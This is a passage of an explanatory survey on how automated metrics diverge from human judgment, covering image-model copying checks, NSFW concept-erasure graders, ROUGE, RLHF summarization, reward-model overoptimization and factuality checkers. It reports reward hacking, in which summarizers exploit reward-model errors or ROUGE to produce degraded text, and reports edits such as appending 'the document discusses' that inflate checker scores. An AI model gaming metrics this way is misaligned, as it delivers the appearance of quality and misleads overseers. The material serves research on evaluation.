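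When the researchers repeated the 50,000-prompt search with the new model, they found no copies. They then compared each generated image with the entire training set, in case the model had copied an image from a different prompt, and again found none. This is strong evidence of an improvement, but a model that copies about once per 17,000 images could still pass a test of this size. People also checked only the images that the program ranked as similar, so they would not have seen a copy that it ranked as dissimilar.

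OpenAI did not publish FID scores for any of these pairs of models, so its account contains no direct conflict between an automated quality metric and human judgment. Inspection and measurement instead complemented each other. Inspecting samples showed that the CEO images had changed, and caption counts gave a likely reason. For copying, the program narrowed the search enough for people to finish it and decide which matches were real copies.

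### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Filtering the training data is expensive because any change to the filter means training the model again. It may also achieve little. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered its training data, with the older version 1.4. Across four sets of prompts, the newer model produced only about 2% fewer images that a classifier flagged as unsafe, and on three of the four sets it produced more. The two versions differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

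Many researchers therefore work on concept erasure, which means fine-tuning or steering a finished model so that it stops producing a concept, such as nudity. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form of fine-tuning, which changes the model until its noise estimate for "nudity" matches the original model's estimate for something neutral, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. A second part of the training objective keeps the estimate for the neutral prompt the same, to limit damage to other images.

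Steering leaves the model as it is and changes how it generates each image, for example by adding a term to the usual guidance that pushes the image away from "nudity".

To test whether erasure worked, researchers usually generate images from prompts that tend to produce the unwanted concept, then run a detector on the images. The flag rate is the share of images that the detector flags as unsafe. For nudity, the usual detector is NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. Researchers choose a threshold and flag any image with a body part that scores above it. Q16 detects a broader range of inappropriate content, including violence, by comparing the image's CLIP vector with vectors that represent inappropriate and acceptable content.

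The NudeNet threshold greatly affects the result. Bui and colleagues tested five erasure methods on 4,703 prompts and reported the flag rate at four thresholds. AGE is their own method.

| Method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 13.84% | 9.27% | 4.74% | 1.68% |
| UCE | 6.87% | 3.42% | 0.68% | 0.21% |
| ESD | 5.32% | 2.36% | 0.74% | 0.23% |
| AP | 3.64% | 1.70% | 0.40% | 0.06% |
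| AGE | 5.06% | 1.53% | 0.32% | 0.04% |

CA's flag rate is eight times higher at the lowest threshold than at the highest for the same images. Some rankings also change with the threshold. AP is best at 0.3, but AGE is best at the other three thresholds, and ESD beats UCE at 0.3 and 0.5 but not at 0.7 or 0.8. At 0.8, AGE leads AP by about one image out of 4,703.

Human labels can show whether a detector is accurate at a given threshold. Chen and colleagues had three experts label each of 8,015 generated images for nudity, violence and horror. NudeNet agreed with the experts' majority verdict on nudity for 81.8% of the images. A useless program that never flagged anything would have agreed for 84%, because the experts found nudity in only 16% of the images. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to judge a detector of something uncommon. For their own tests of erasure methods, Chen and colleagues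 chose a model that answers questions about images, partly because it was more accurate.

Checking a small sample by hand can make a detector better. While building a classifier to block sexual images from DALL·E 3, OpenAI used another company's image detector to clean up the training labels. OpenAI found the detector's yes-or-no outputs unreliable, so staff checked 1,024 images by hand and chose a new threshold for its confidence score. The first version of OpenAI's classifier caught only 1 of 64 difficult images, many of which had offensive content in a small area. After the cleaning and several other improvements, it caught 50. On a separate test, its false positive rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

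### The same images under different graders

A flag rate doesn't measure image quality. If a model responded to every prompt with grey static, NudeNet would find no exposed body parts and the flag rate would be zero. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that an erasure method can get a low flag rate by making the images collapse.

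To compare graders, they scored the same images in two ways. One grader was NudeNet, with a threshold of 0.8. The other was Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. For nudity, it sorted each image into one of four categories:

- **Not relevant:** no person is visible.
- **Safe:** a person is visible and fully covered.
- **Partial:** some sensitive areas are exposed, or the person wears a swimsuit or underwear.
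- **Full:** the image shows clear, explicit nudity.

The safety rate is the share of images in the safe and partial categories, so an image without a person doesn't count as a success.

The table shows some results for Ring-A-Bell, a set of 79 prompts designed to get past safeguards. All the methods use Stable Diffusion 1.4. RECE edits the model's weights. SAFREE shifts the prompt's vectors away from unwanted meanings, and SGF adds further steering. EBSG, which Kil and colleagues developed, steers the affected parts of an image towards a safe alternative, such as a clothed person.

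| Method | Flagged by NudeNet | Full nudity | Not relevant | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 63.3% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 45.6% |
| RECE | 8.9% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| SAFREE | 8.9% | 11.4% | 5.1% | 83.5% |
| SAFREE + SGF | 1.3% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 84.8% |
| EBSG | 11.4% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 96.2% |

RECE and SAFREE have the same flag rate, but nearly half of RECE's images contain no visible person. Some of these images may not be ruined, because the "not relevant" category also includes coherent pictures of something else. When Kil and colleagues inspected EBSG's "not relevant" images in a separate test, all of them were coherent but didn't match the prompt.

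The evidence for collapse is clearer in a stress test of SLD, an older steering method. The researchers removed a built-in limit on SLD's strength and raised the strength far beyond normal levels. At the highest level, the vision-language model classified 85% of the images from SLD's strongest version as not relevant. The paper also shows examples where strong guidance had reduced the image to noise and NudeNet classified the result as safe.

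Researchers often check for damage by measuring FID on ordinary prompts, but this can miss problems that appear only on unsafe ones. RECE had a better FID than SLD's strongest standard version on COCO captions (10.3 compared with 18.5), but its images on Ring-A-Bell were four times as likely to contain no visible person.

The choice of grader also changed which method came first. SAFREE with SGF had the lowest NudeNet flag rate on all four sets of nudity prompts, but EBSG had the highest safety rate on all four when a vision-language model graded the images. The two graders disagreed about many images. On P4DN, a set of 151 prompts, the vision-language model found full nudity in 39 of the images from SAFREE with SGF, while NudeNet flagged only 9. Collapse doesn't explain the change in ranking, because at most 7.6% of this method's images were irrelevant.

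Part of the reason may be that the graders have different thresholds for nudity. The "partial" category, which counts as safe in the safety rate, includes some topless images that NudeNet may flag. On the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, NudeNet flagged 42.5% of EBSG's images, while the vision-language model found full nudity in only 15.4%. A developer who wants no exposed breasts might reasonably care more about NudeNet's figure.

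Each winner was also connected to the grader that favoured it. Kil and colleagues created both EBSG and the four-category test. They also say that SGF uses NudeNet to direct part of its steering, so the same detector may have helped shape the images and then graded them. But using NudeNet did not guarantee a good score. Safe Denoiser, another addition to SAFREE, also uses it and had higher flag rates than SAFREE alone.

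The disagreement was even larger for self-harm, where Q16 replaced NudeNet. Q16 flagged 13.3% of the images from SLD's strongest version, the lowest rate of any method, compared with 81.7% for the model with no safeguard. The vision-language model gave that version a safety rate of 5.0%, also the lowest of any method, compared with 43.3% for the unprotected model. For this topic, a picture with no people and no sign of self-harm counts as not relevant, so a harmless picture of something else lowers the safety rate, even though a developer concerned only with harm might find it acceptable.

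Kil and colleagues checked the vision-language model against people by asking 20 volunteers to sort 400 images from eight topics into the same four categories. They kept the 328 images that received at least three votes. The model matched the majority on 62.2% of them, or 82.6% when safe and partial counted as one category. With those two categories combined, agreement was highest for sexual content (93.0% of 43 images) and lowest for harassment (70.0% of 40).

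The model was too strict overall. It placed 85 images in the "full" category, but the volunteers agreed on only 32 of them. It missed 2 of the 34 that the volunteers put there. It was much better at recognising irrelevant images, and the volunteers agreed with all 79 it put in that category. This supports using it to find images that have lost their subject, which NudeNet cannot do.

The volunteers' answers did not settle which ranking was right. The study compared them only with the vision-language model's answers, not with results from NudeNet or Q16. The volunteers saw images from the unprotected model, SAFREE and EBSG, but none from RECE or SAFREE with SGF. Kil and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in rankings doesn't show which grader is correct about an individual image.

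### A second judge that mostly agreed

Another comparison gave NudeNet much more support. In *CGCE*, Nguyen and Patel (2025) introduced an erasure method that detects unsafe prompts and alters their vectors before the model generates an image. They first ranked methods with NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45. To check that the results did not depend on NudeNet, they then asked GPT-4o mini whether each image was unsafe.

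Both graders scored the unprotected model and five erasure methods on five sets of prompts, giving 75 pairwise comparisons. They agreed on the order in 73, and both disagreements were between ESD and the strongest version of SLD. In Kil and colleagues' Ring-A-Bell results, by contrast, NudeNet and the vision-language model agreed on the order in 62 of the 76 pairs whose flag rates differed.

The large gaps between methods help explain the stronger agreement. On Nguyen and Patel's version of Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet flagged 3.9% of the images from CGCE and 74.7% of those from SAFREE. Two graders can make many different mistakes and still agree about a gap that large. The graders still disagreed about some individual rates. On a set called P4D, NudeNet flagged 40.8% of the images from SLD's strongest version, but GPT-4o mini classified only 18.8% as unsafe.

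SAFREE's flag rate of 74.7% also differs from the 8.9% that Kil and colleagues found. The two studies used different thresholds and selections of Ring-A-Bell prompts, so the rates cannot be compared directly.

Nguyen and Patel call their second test "human-aligned", but it involved no human raters. Agreement between the two automated graders makes it less likely that the ranking came from a quirk of NudeNet. It does not rule out image collapse, because both graders checked only for unsafe content and could pass an image of pure noise. The study's FID scores came from ordinary COCO captions, so they would not show whether a method ruined images only when the prompt was unsafe.

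## Training summarizers on human preferences while ROUGE stood still

Researchers have used ROUGE to grade machine-written summaries for more than 20 years. It measures how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote for the same text. In 2020, OpenAI trained language models on people's choices between summaries. Readers clearly preferred the summaries the models wrote after this training, but those summaries had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the ones from before it.

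### How ROUGE scores a summary

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced several versions of the score. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with the human-written reference, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the overlap by the length of the new summary gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. Researchers usually combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and multiply it by 100.

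In an invented example, the reference is "The council closed the bridge after engineers found cracks." Two models produce these summaries:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city shut the bridge because inspectors discovered cracks. | 44.4 | 12.5 | 44.4 |
| The council found the bridge after engineers closed cracks. | 100 | 50 | 77.8 |

All three sentences have nine words, so precision, recall and F1 are equal for each summary. The first summary is accurate but shares only four words with the reference ("the" twice, "bridge" and "cracks"), so its ROUGE-1 is 4 ÷ 9. The second puts the reference's nine words in a nonsensical order, so its ROUGE-1 is 1. It also scores much higher than the first on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, even though those metrics take some account of word order.

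People who summarize the same article choose different words too. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared human summaries of news articles with other people's summaries of the same articles and found an average ROUGE-L of only 28.5. When each article had a single reference, replacing it with another person's summary often changed how ROUGE ranked the models. Still, by 2010 the field expected every summarization paper to report ROUGE, and human evaluation had become unusual at its main conferences, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of how researchers test generated text.

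### Training a model to raise its ROUGE score

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained three versions of a network to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The first learned to predict each word of the human-written summary. The second used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. For each article, this version produced one summary by sampling words at random and another by always choosing the most likely word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less likely if it had the lower one. The third version combined the two methods.

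Five crowd workers then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the reference | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Maximize ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest scores and by far the least readable summaries. Many ended in short, broken sentences. Its summary of an article about a Formula One race ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." but had a ROUGE-1 of 50, while the other two models' summaries had 41.6 and 44.

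The combined method improved both ROUGE and the human ratings, so a higher ROUGE score sometimes meant a better summarizer. But a higher score alone could not show which of the two models had really improved. ROUGE-2, which the training did not reward, provided a small hint, because the combined model scored slightly higher on it than the model trained on ROUGE-L (15.82 compared with 15.75).

### Training on people's choices

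Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, replaced ROUGE with a reward based on human judgment. They used posts from Reddit, a discussion site, whose authors had added their own short summaries. They first fine-tuned language models to imitate those summaries, which gave them "supervised" models to start from. The rest of the training had three steps:

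1. **Collect comparisons.** Paid labelers read a post and chose the better of two summaries. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed unclear wording. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons.
2. **Train a reward model.** This model gives each summary a score, r. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r of the preferred summary − r of the other), where σ turns the difference into a probability. If two summaries have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a labeler will prefer either one. If one is ahead by 1 point, the chance is 73%.
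3. **Train the summarizer.** The supervised model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

In the third step, the full reward R for a summary y of a post x includes a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) ÷ π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π_RL is the probability that the model in training assigns to the summary, and π_SFT is the probability that the original supervised model assigns to it. The researchers set β to 0.05. If training has made a summary 100 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23. The log term averaged over the new model's summaries is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The penalty keeps the model's summaries close to the kind that the reward model was trained to score, and it discourages the model from settling on a single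 style.

Labelers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Part of the gain came from length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries and labelers tended to prefer those. After an adjustment for length, labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than before. Labelers can be misled by a model trained on their preferences, so the researchers also judged some of the pairs themselves. They agreed with the labelers 73% of the time, as often as the labelers agreed with each other.

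On the same kind of Reddit posts, the models trained on human feedback had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models. A developer who looked only at ROUGE would have concluded that the expensive new training had not improved the summaries.

### How ROUGE lost its signal

The researchers also checked, for individual pairs of summaries, how often different methods picked the one a labeler preferred. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so neither had the advantage of coming from a better one. Random guessing would match the labeler 50% of the time.

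| Source of the summaries | Another labeler | Reward model (6.7B) | ROUGE | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, 1.3B | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| Supervised model, 6.7B | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Human-feedback model, 6.7B | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |

ROUGE was a weak guide to the quality of the supervised models' summaries and no guide to the quality of the human-feedback model's. The human-feedback model began as a supervised model and was the same size as the larger supervised model, so the additional training most likely made ROUGE useless for judging the model's summaries.

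Some of the drop occurred because the comparisons became harder, and labelers also agreed with each other less often. But the reward model was still right 62.3% of the time, so the summaries still differed in ways that people cared about and a program could detect. Even summary length predicted people's preferences better than ROUGE did.

The gains in quality suggest a reason ROUGE stood still. Human feedback improved coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary contains, more than it improved accuracy or coherence. ROUGE can detect when a summary misses the main point, because such a summary usually shares fewer words with the reference. Once most summaries cover the main point, the remaining differences in quality may have little to do with shared words.

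ROUGE did sometimes match the labelers' judgments. When the Reddit-trained models summarized news articles, the human-feedback models got higher ROUGE scores than the supervised ones, and the labelers also judged them better.

### When the reward model stops tracking people

A reward model is also an automated metric, and training against it can go wrong, as training against ROUGE did. To test how far they could optimize against their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against an earlier version of it, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers compared the resulting summaries with the reference summaries.

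Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labelers liked the summaries less and less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, a problem called overoptimization. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

The researchers published eight summaries from a model that had reached a KL divergence of 250. The summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight contained "???" and "pls". The reward model gave these summaries high scores, but anyone who read two or three would have seen that something was wrong.

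Smaller tests had already exposed some of the reward model's errors, which a summarizer can learn to exploit during reinforcement learning. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. That model also gave a higher score to a post's title repeated twice than to the title alone in about 42% of cases.

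Stiennon and colleagues also compared ROUGE with three reward models as optimization targets. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N summaries and a program keeps the one with the highest score, with N up to 2,048. As N grew, the quality of summaries chosen by ROUGE score peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, and it also appeared to decline much faster after the peak.

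Measuring this effect in detail would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and used the gold model to measure the real result. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

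Best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. In the best-of-N formula, the gold score rises until d = α ÷ 2β and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score would peak at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 outputs. Choosing the best of 60,000 would cut the score to about 0.66, even though the small reward model would score each chosen output higher. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

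Random error in the reward model cannot fully explain the fall in quality. Suppose the model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing high-scoring outputs then selects partly for noise, so only half of the apparent improvement is real, but quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the reward model must make systematic errors on the unusual outputs that heavy optimization produces.

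Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved it. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted mainly like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work has extended the pattern. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds a constant multiple of log M, further optimization helps little without more human data, and doubling the useful K requires squaring the number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes the same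 rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

These follow-up studies used models in place of people. They show what happens when a metric approximates its target imperfectly, but their results would not reveal an error shared by the small and gold models. The experiment by Stiennon and colleagues is still the best evidence that real human preference falls.

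### GPT-3 and the news summarizers

ROUGE scores also conflicted with human judgments of models that had never been trained to imitate the references. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) prompted a version of GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, to summarize articles in one or three sentences. They compared its summaries with those of BRIO, which was fine-tuned on news summaries and had the best published ROUGE scores, and T0, which was fine-tuned on many tasks, including news summarization.

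For each of 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from 2022, three people picked the best and worst summaries, and they could pick more than one. The table shows how often each model won the majority vote for best summary, alongside its ROUGE-L score.

| Model | Best, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Best, BBC | ROUGE-L, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
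| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

On the BBC articles, ROUGE-L ranked the three models in the reverse of the human order. GPT-3 scored 6.7 points below BRIO on CNN articles and 20.4 points below it on BBC articles. Earlier studies had found ROUGE unreliable for small differences but treated gaps of 5 points or more as meaningful.

The human ratings and ROUGE scores came from different articles. Goyal and colleagues used new articles for the human test because GPT-3 might have seen the standard test sets during training, but they calculated ROUGE on 500 older articles from each test set, which came with reference summaries. They saw no obvious difference in GPT-3's quality on the older articles, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain a reversal this large. They also replaced BRIO's obvious failures on about 30% of the BBC articles, which helped BRIO in the human test, but GPT-3's summaries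 were longer, which may have helped GPT-3. People also disagreed with one another, and all three raters agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles.

The reference summaries were a large part of the problem. The standard BBC dataset uses an article's first sentence as its summary, while the CNN dataset uses the bullet points that accompany the article. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers had given the CNN and Daily Mail bullet points an average of 5.54 out of 7, lower than the 6.23 they gave the first three sentences of each article. A model fine-tuned on such references learns their style, which raises its ROUGE score. T0's scores fit this explanation. It beat GPT-3 on ROUGE for the three datasets included in its training but not for Newsroom, which was not included.

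The comparison shows that ROUGE can score the wrong model higher. It does not isolate the effect of any training method, because the three models differ in size, data and training.

### Fifty articles and four metrics

ROUGE did better in Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*. Seven professional proofreaders ranked summaries by GPT-4, FlanT5 and StableLM for 100 articles from each of three news collections. They ranked them by overall preference and for three narrower purposes, such as monitoring world events. Comparing each pair of models for each collection and purpose gives 36 results. The researchers calculated how often each metric picked the same winner as the proofreaders, which is its pairwise accuracy:

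| Metric | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 78% |
| GPT-4, with the proofreaders' instructions | 78% |
| BERTScore | 56% |
| G-Eval | 44% |

BERTScore compares the meanings of words instead of looking for exact matches, and G-Eval prompts a language model to score each summary. Both are newer and more sophisticated than ROUGE, but BERTScore was only slightly better than guessing and G-Eval was worse.

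This is fairly weak evidence in ROUGE's favour. ROUGE scores don't depend on what the reader wants the summary for, so they gave only nine separate predictions, each counted four times. GPT-4 was also grading its own summaries. And the summaries may have been easier to rank with ROUGE than those in Goyal and colleagues' study, which compared a model that had learned the references' style with one that hadn't.

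The proofreaders' preferences also changed with the purpose of the summary. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, they preferred StableLM to GPT-4 only 21% of the time overall, but 76% of the time when judging which summary best captured the main details. A metric that gives each summary a single score can't match both sets of preferences.

The study's most practical finding is that a small human evaluation is often enough. When Shaib and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 articles from their 100, the preferred model never changed from the full set. With 25 articles, it occasionally did. Fifty articles are enough to detect a clear preference, but not a close one. StableLM beat FlanT5 by 54% to 46% on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and with 50 new articles the margin of error would be about 14 points. Redrawing from the same 100 articles also understates how much a new sample could differ.

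### Grading summaries in 2025 and 2026

Casola and colleagues found that ROUGE is still the most common metric, appearing in 79% of recent summarization papers from three major conferences, compared with 44% for BERTScore. They also asked three students to rate summaries by newer models, and the ratings correlated weakly or not at all with the metrics they tested. Human evaluation can be much rarer in specialist fields. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) reports that only 20% of studies of legal summaries included it.

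Many researchers now use LLM judges, sometimes in place of people. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the Reddit experiment using GPT-3.5 instead of human labelers to choose between the summaries.

More careful studies use both human and automated evaluation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three crowd workers rated each summary separately for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. The five models did the same, but the researchers excluded each model's verdict on its own summaries. Depending on the model being compared, people ranked the human summary higher 66% to 90% of the time, and the LLM judges did so 70% to 95%. People found the human summaries more informative and faithful but rated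 those by GPT-5.4 and Claude as more coherent.

This contradicts earlier findings that people like model-written summaries at least as much as human ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single overall preference rewards fluency. That can't fully explain the contradiction, because their own raters also preferred the human summaries overall, although rating each quality first may have influenced their ranking. Their test also included very long documents and sets of several documents, which are harder to summarize than ordinary news articles.

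LLM judges don't always agree with people this well. In *Information Satisfaction* (2026), 20 people made 420 choices between summaries of research papers. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement, ROUGE scored between 0.03 and 0.12, and two LLM judges, Prometheus-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, scored slightly below 0. ROUGE was at a disadvantage because its references were only the papers' titles. Both judges were far less capable than those in Liu and colleagues' study. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), which tested nine small models, found that judges favoured their own summaries more strongly when these shared fewer words with human-written ones.

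Researchers still test LLM judges on old summaries. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared 17 judges with human ratings of 1,600 summaries from SummEval, whose 16 summarizers date from 2017 to 2019. GenEval became less accurate as image generators improved, and ROUGE stopped predicting preferences after a single round of training. A judge that agrees with people about SummEval's summaries may therefore disagree with them about a current model's.

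## Training summarizers not to invent facts

A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it. Language models often add details that the source doesn't contain, partly because they learn from summaries that do the same. In XSum, the standard dataset of BBC articles, each summary is an article's first sentence and the source is the rest of the article, so the summary may include a name or number that the source lacks. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, had people check a sample of these summaries. They rated the summary faithful in only 23.6% of their judgments.

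Developers can remove unsupported summaries from the training data, or use reinforcement learning to reward a model for summaries that an automated checker rates as supported. They often use a checker to measure the result as well.

### How the checkers work

An entailment checker estimates the probability that one text follows from another, in this case that a summary follows from its source.

A question-answering checker writes questions about the summary, answers each one from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) uses yes-or-no questions. When the answer from the summary is "yes", a "no" from the source means the two conflict, and an "unknown" means the summary has added something.

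Other checkers are models trained specifically to score a source and summary together. Researchers can also give both texts to an LLM judge and ask for a score.

All of these methods test whether the source supports the summary, not whether the summary is useful. Suppose a source reads: "Riverside Hospital opened in 1962. On Monday its managers said the emergency department would close in March because too few doctors had applied for jobs there. Patients will have to travel 30 miles to Northgate." The table compares three hypothetical summaries of it.

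| Summary | Words found in the source | Supported | Gives the main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside Hospital opened in 1962. | 100% | Yes | No |
| A lack of doctors will shut the emergency department at Riverside Hospital in March. | 64% | Yes | Yes |
| Riverside Hospital will close in March. | 100% | No | No |

The first summary copies a sentence from the source exactly, so an accurate checker would give it a perfect score even though it leaves out the news. The second is far better, but its different wording makes it harder to verify. The third uses only words from the source but is wrong, because only one department is closing.

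### Copying as an explanation for better scores

*FEQA* (2020), which introduced a question-answering checker, noted that models make more factual errors when they reword the source more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, therefore asked whether methods for improving faithfulness work mainly by making models copy more. They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the source. On Gigaword, where a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article, models with higher coverage tended to score higher on all three automated checkers in the study.

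They then measured how much faithfulness a model could gain through copying alone:

1. They sorted the training examples by coverage and split them into four groups of similar size.
2. They fine-tuned BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, separately on each group. These four control models used no special method to improve faithfulness. A fifth model, the baseline, trained on all the data.
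3. For 200 summaries from each model, three crowd workers judged whether the article supported the summary. A model's faithfulness score is the average percentage of workers who said it did.
4. They plotted the control models' faithfulness against their coverage to produce a trade-off curve. A method improves on copying only if it lies above this curve.

They compared the curve with two existing methods. Loss truncation drops training examples that the model predicts badly. DAE uses a checker to find unsupported words in the training summaries and leaves those words out of training. The table shows the Gigaword results. Its last column gives the curve's height, estimated by drawing a straight line between the two nearest control models.

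| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 (least copying) | 50.3 | 71.8 | |
| Control 2 | 60.6 | 79.5 | |
| Control 3 | 73.6 | 86.7 | |
| Control 4 (most copying) | 86.9 | 89.2 | |
| Baseline | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

Loss truncation and DAE both beat the baseline by 3 to 4 points, which a developer could easily report as a success. But both also copied more, and neither beat the curve. On the second dataset, WikiHow, only DAE beat the curve of the two.

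Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying, but their Gigaword figures show only that a developer could have done about as well by training on summaries that copy more. Between the third and fourth control models, faithfulness rises by about 0.2 points for each extra point of coverage. At that rate, loss truncation's additional copying would explain about 0.6 of its 3.8-point gain. The baseline started well below the control models' curve, and the rest of the gain came from closing that gap. With 200 summaries per model, the margin of error is roughly 3 to 5 points, so the small gaps between the two methods and the curve could be noise.

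Ladhak and colleagues' own method, the selector, chooses among summaries written by the four control models. It uses a checker fine-tuned on the crowd workers' judgments to identify the faithful summaries, then picks the one that copies least. Its summaries were about as faithful as the baseline's, with much less copying. When the researchers chose summaries using the human judgments instead of the checker, faithfulness reached 98% with a coverage of 63.6. The 98% is inflated because the same judgments were used to choose and score the summaries, but it shows that at least one of the four models usually produced a faithful summary.

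### Harmless edits that change the score

Checkers also respond to changes that have nothing to do with accuracy. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six checkers: an entailment checker (SummaC-Conv), a question-answering checker (QuestEval), three specially trained models (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) and an LLM judge (GPT-4o mini). It compared two kinds of edit to summaries with known errors. In the first, people corrected the errors. In the second, a GPT-4 model made changes that should not affect accuracy, such as paraphrasing the summary or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. A good checker's score should rise after the first kind of edit and stay roughly the same after the second.

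Correcting the errors did not meaningfully change QuestEval's scores. Adding an irrelevant source sentence to a summary raised its scores from the entailment checker and the three trained models, often by as much as fixing the error did, even though the error was still there. MiniCheck and UniEval also tended to give lower scores when a sentence expressed the same meaning with a "not".

The researchers then added the meaningless phrase "the document discusses" to the end of each summary. This raised the same four checkers' scores by about 0.1 to 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale, about as much as correcting the errors did. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck's score for an unsupported claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49. Such tricks often raised these checkers' scores more than switching from a small summarizer to a large one such as GPT-4 did.

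The LLM judge was the most reliable of the six, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with ConflictBank, an existing dataset that includes articles altered to support false claims. When the source was an altered article, the judge scored a true but unsupported summary above a false but supported one in 3.1% of cases. When the source was accurate, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2%. The model that made the study's harmless edits may have introduced some errors, since the researchers only spot-checked its work.

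### When the reward worked

Training against an imperfect checker can still help. Roit and colleagues first trained T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, to imitate the summaries in XSum. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

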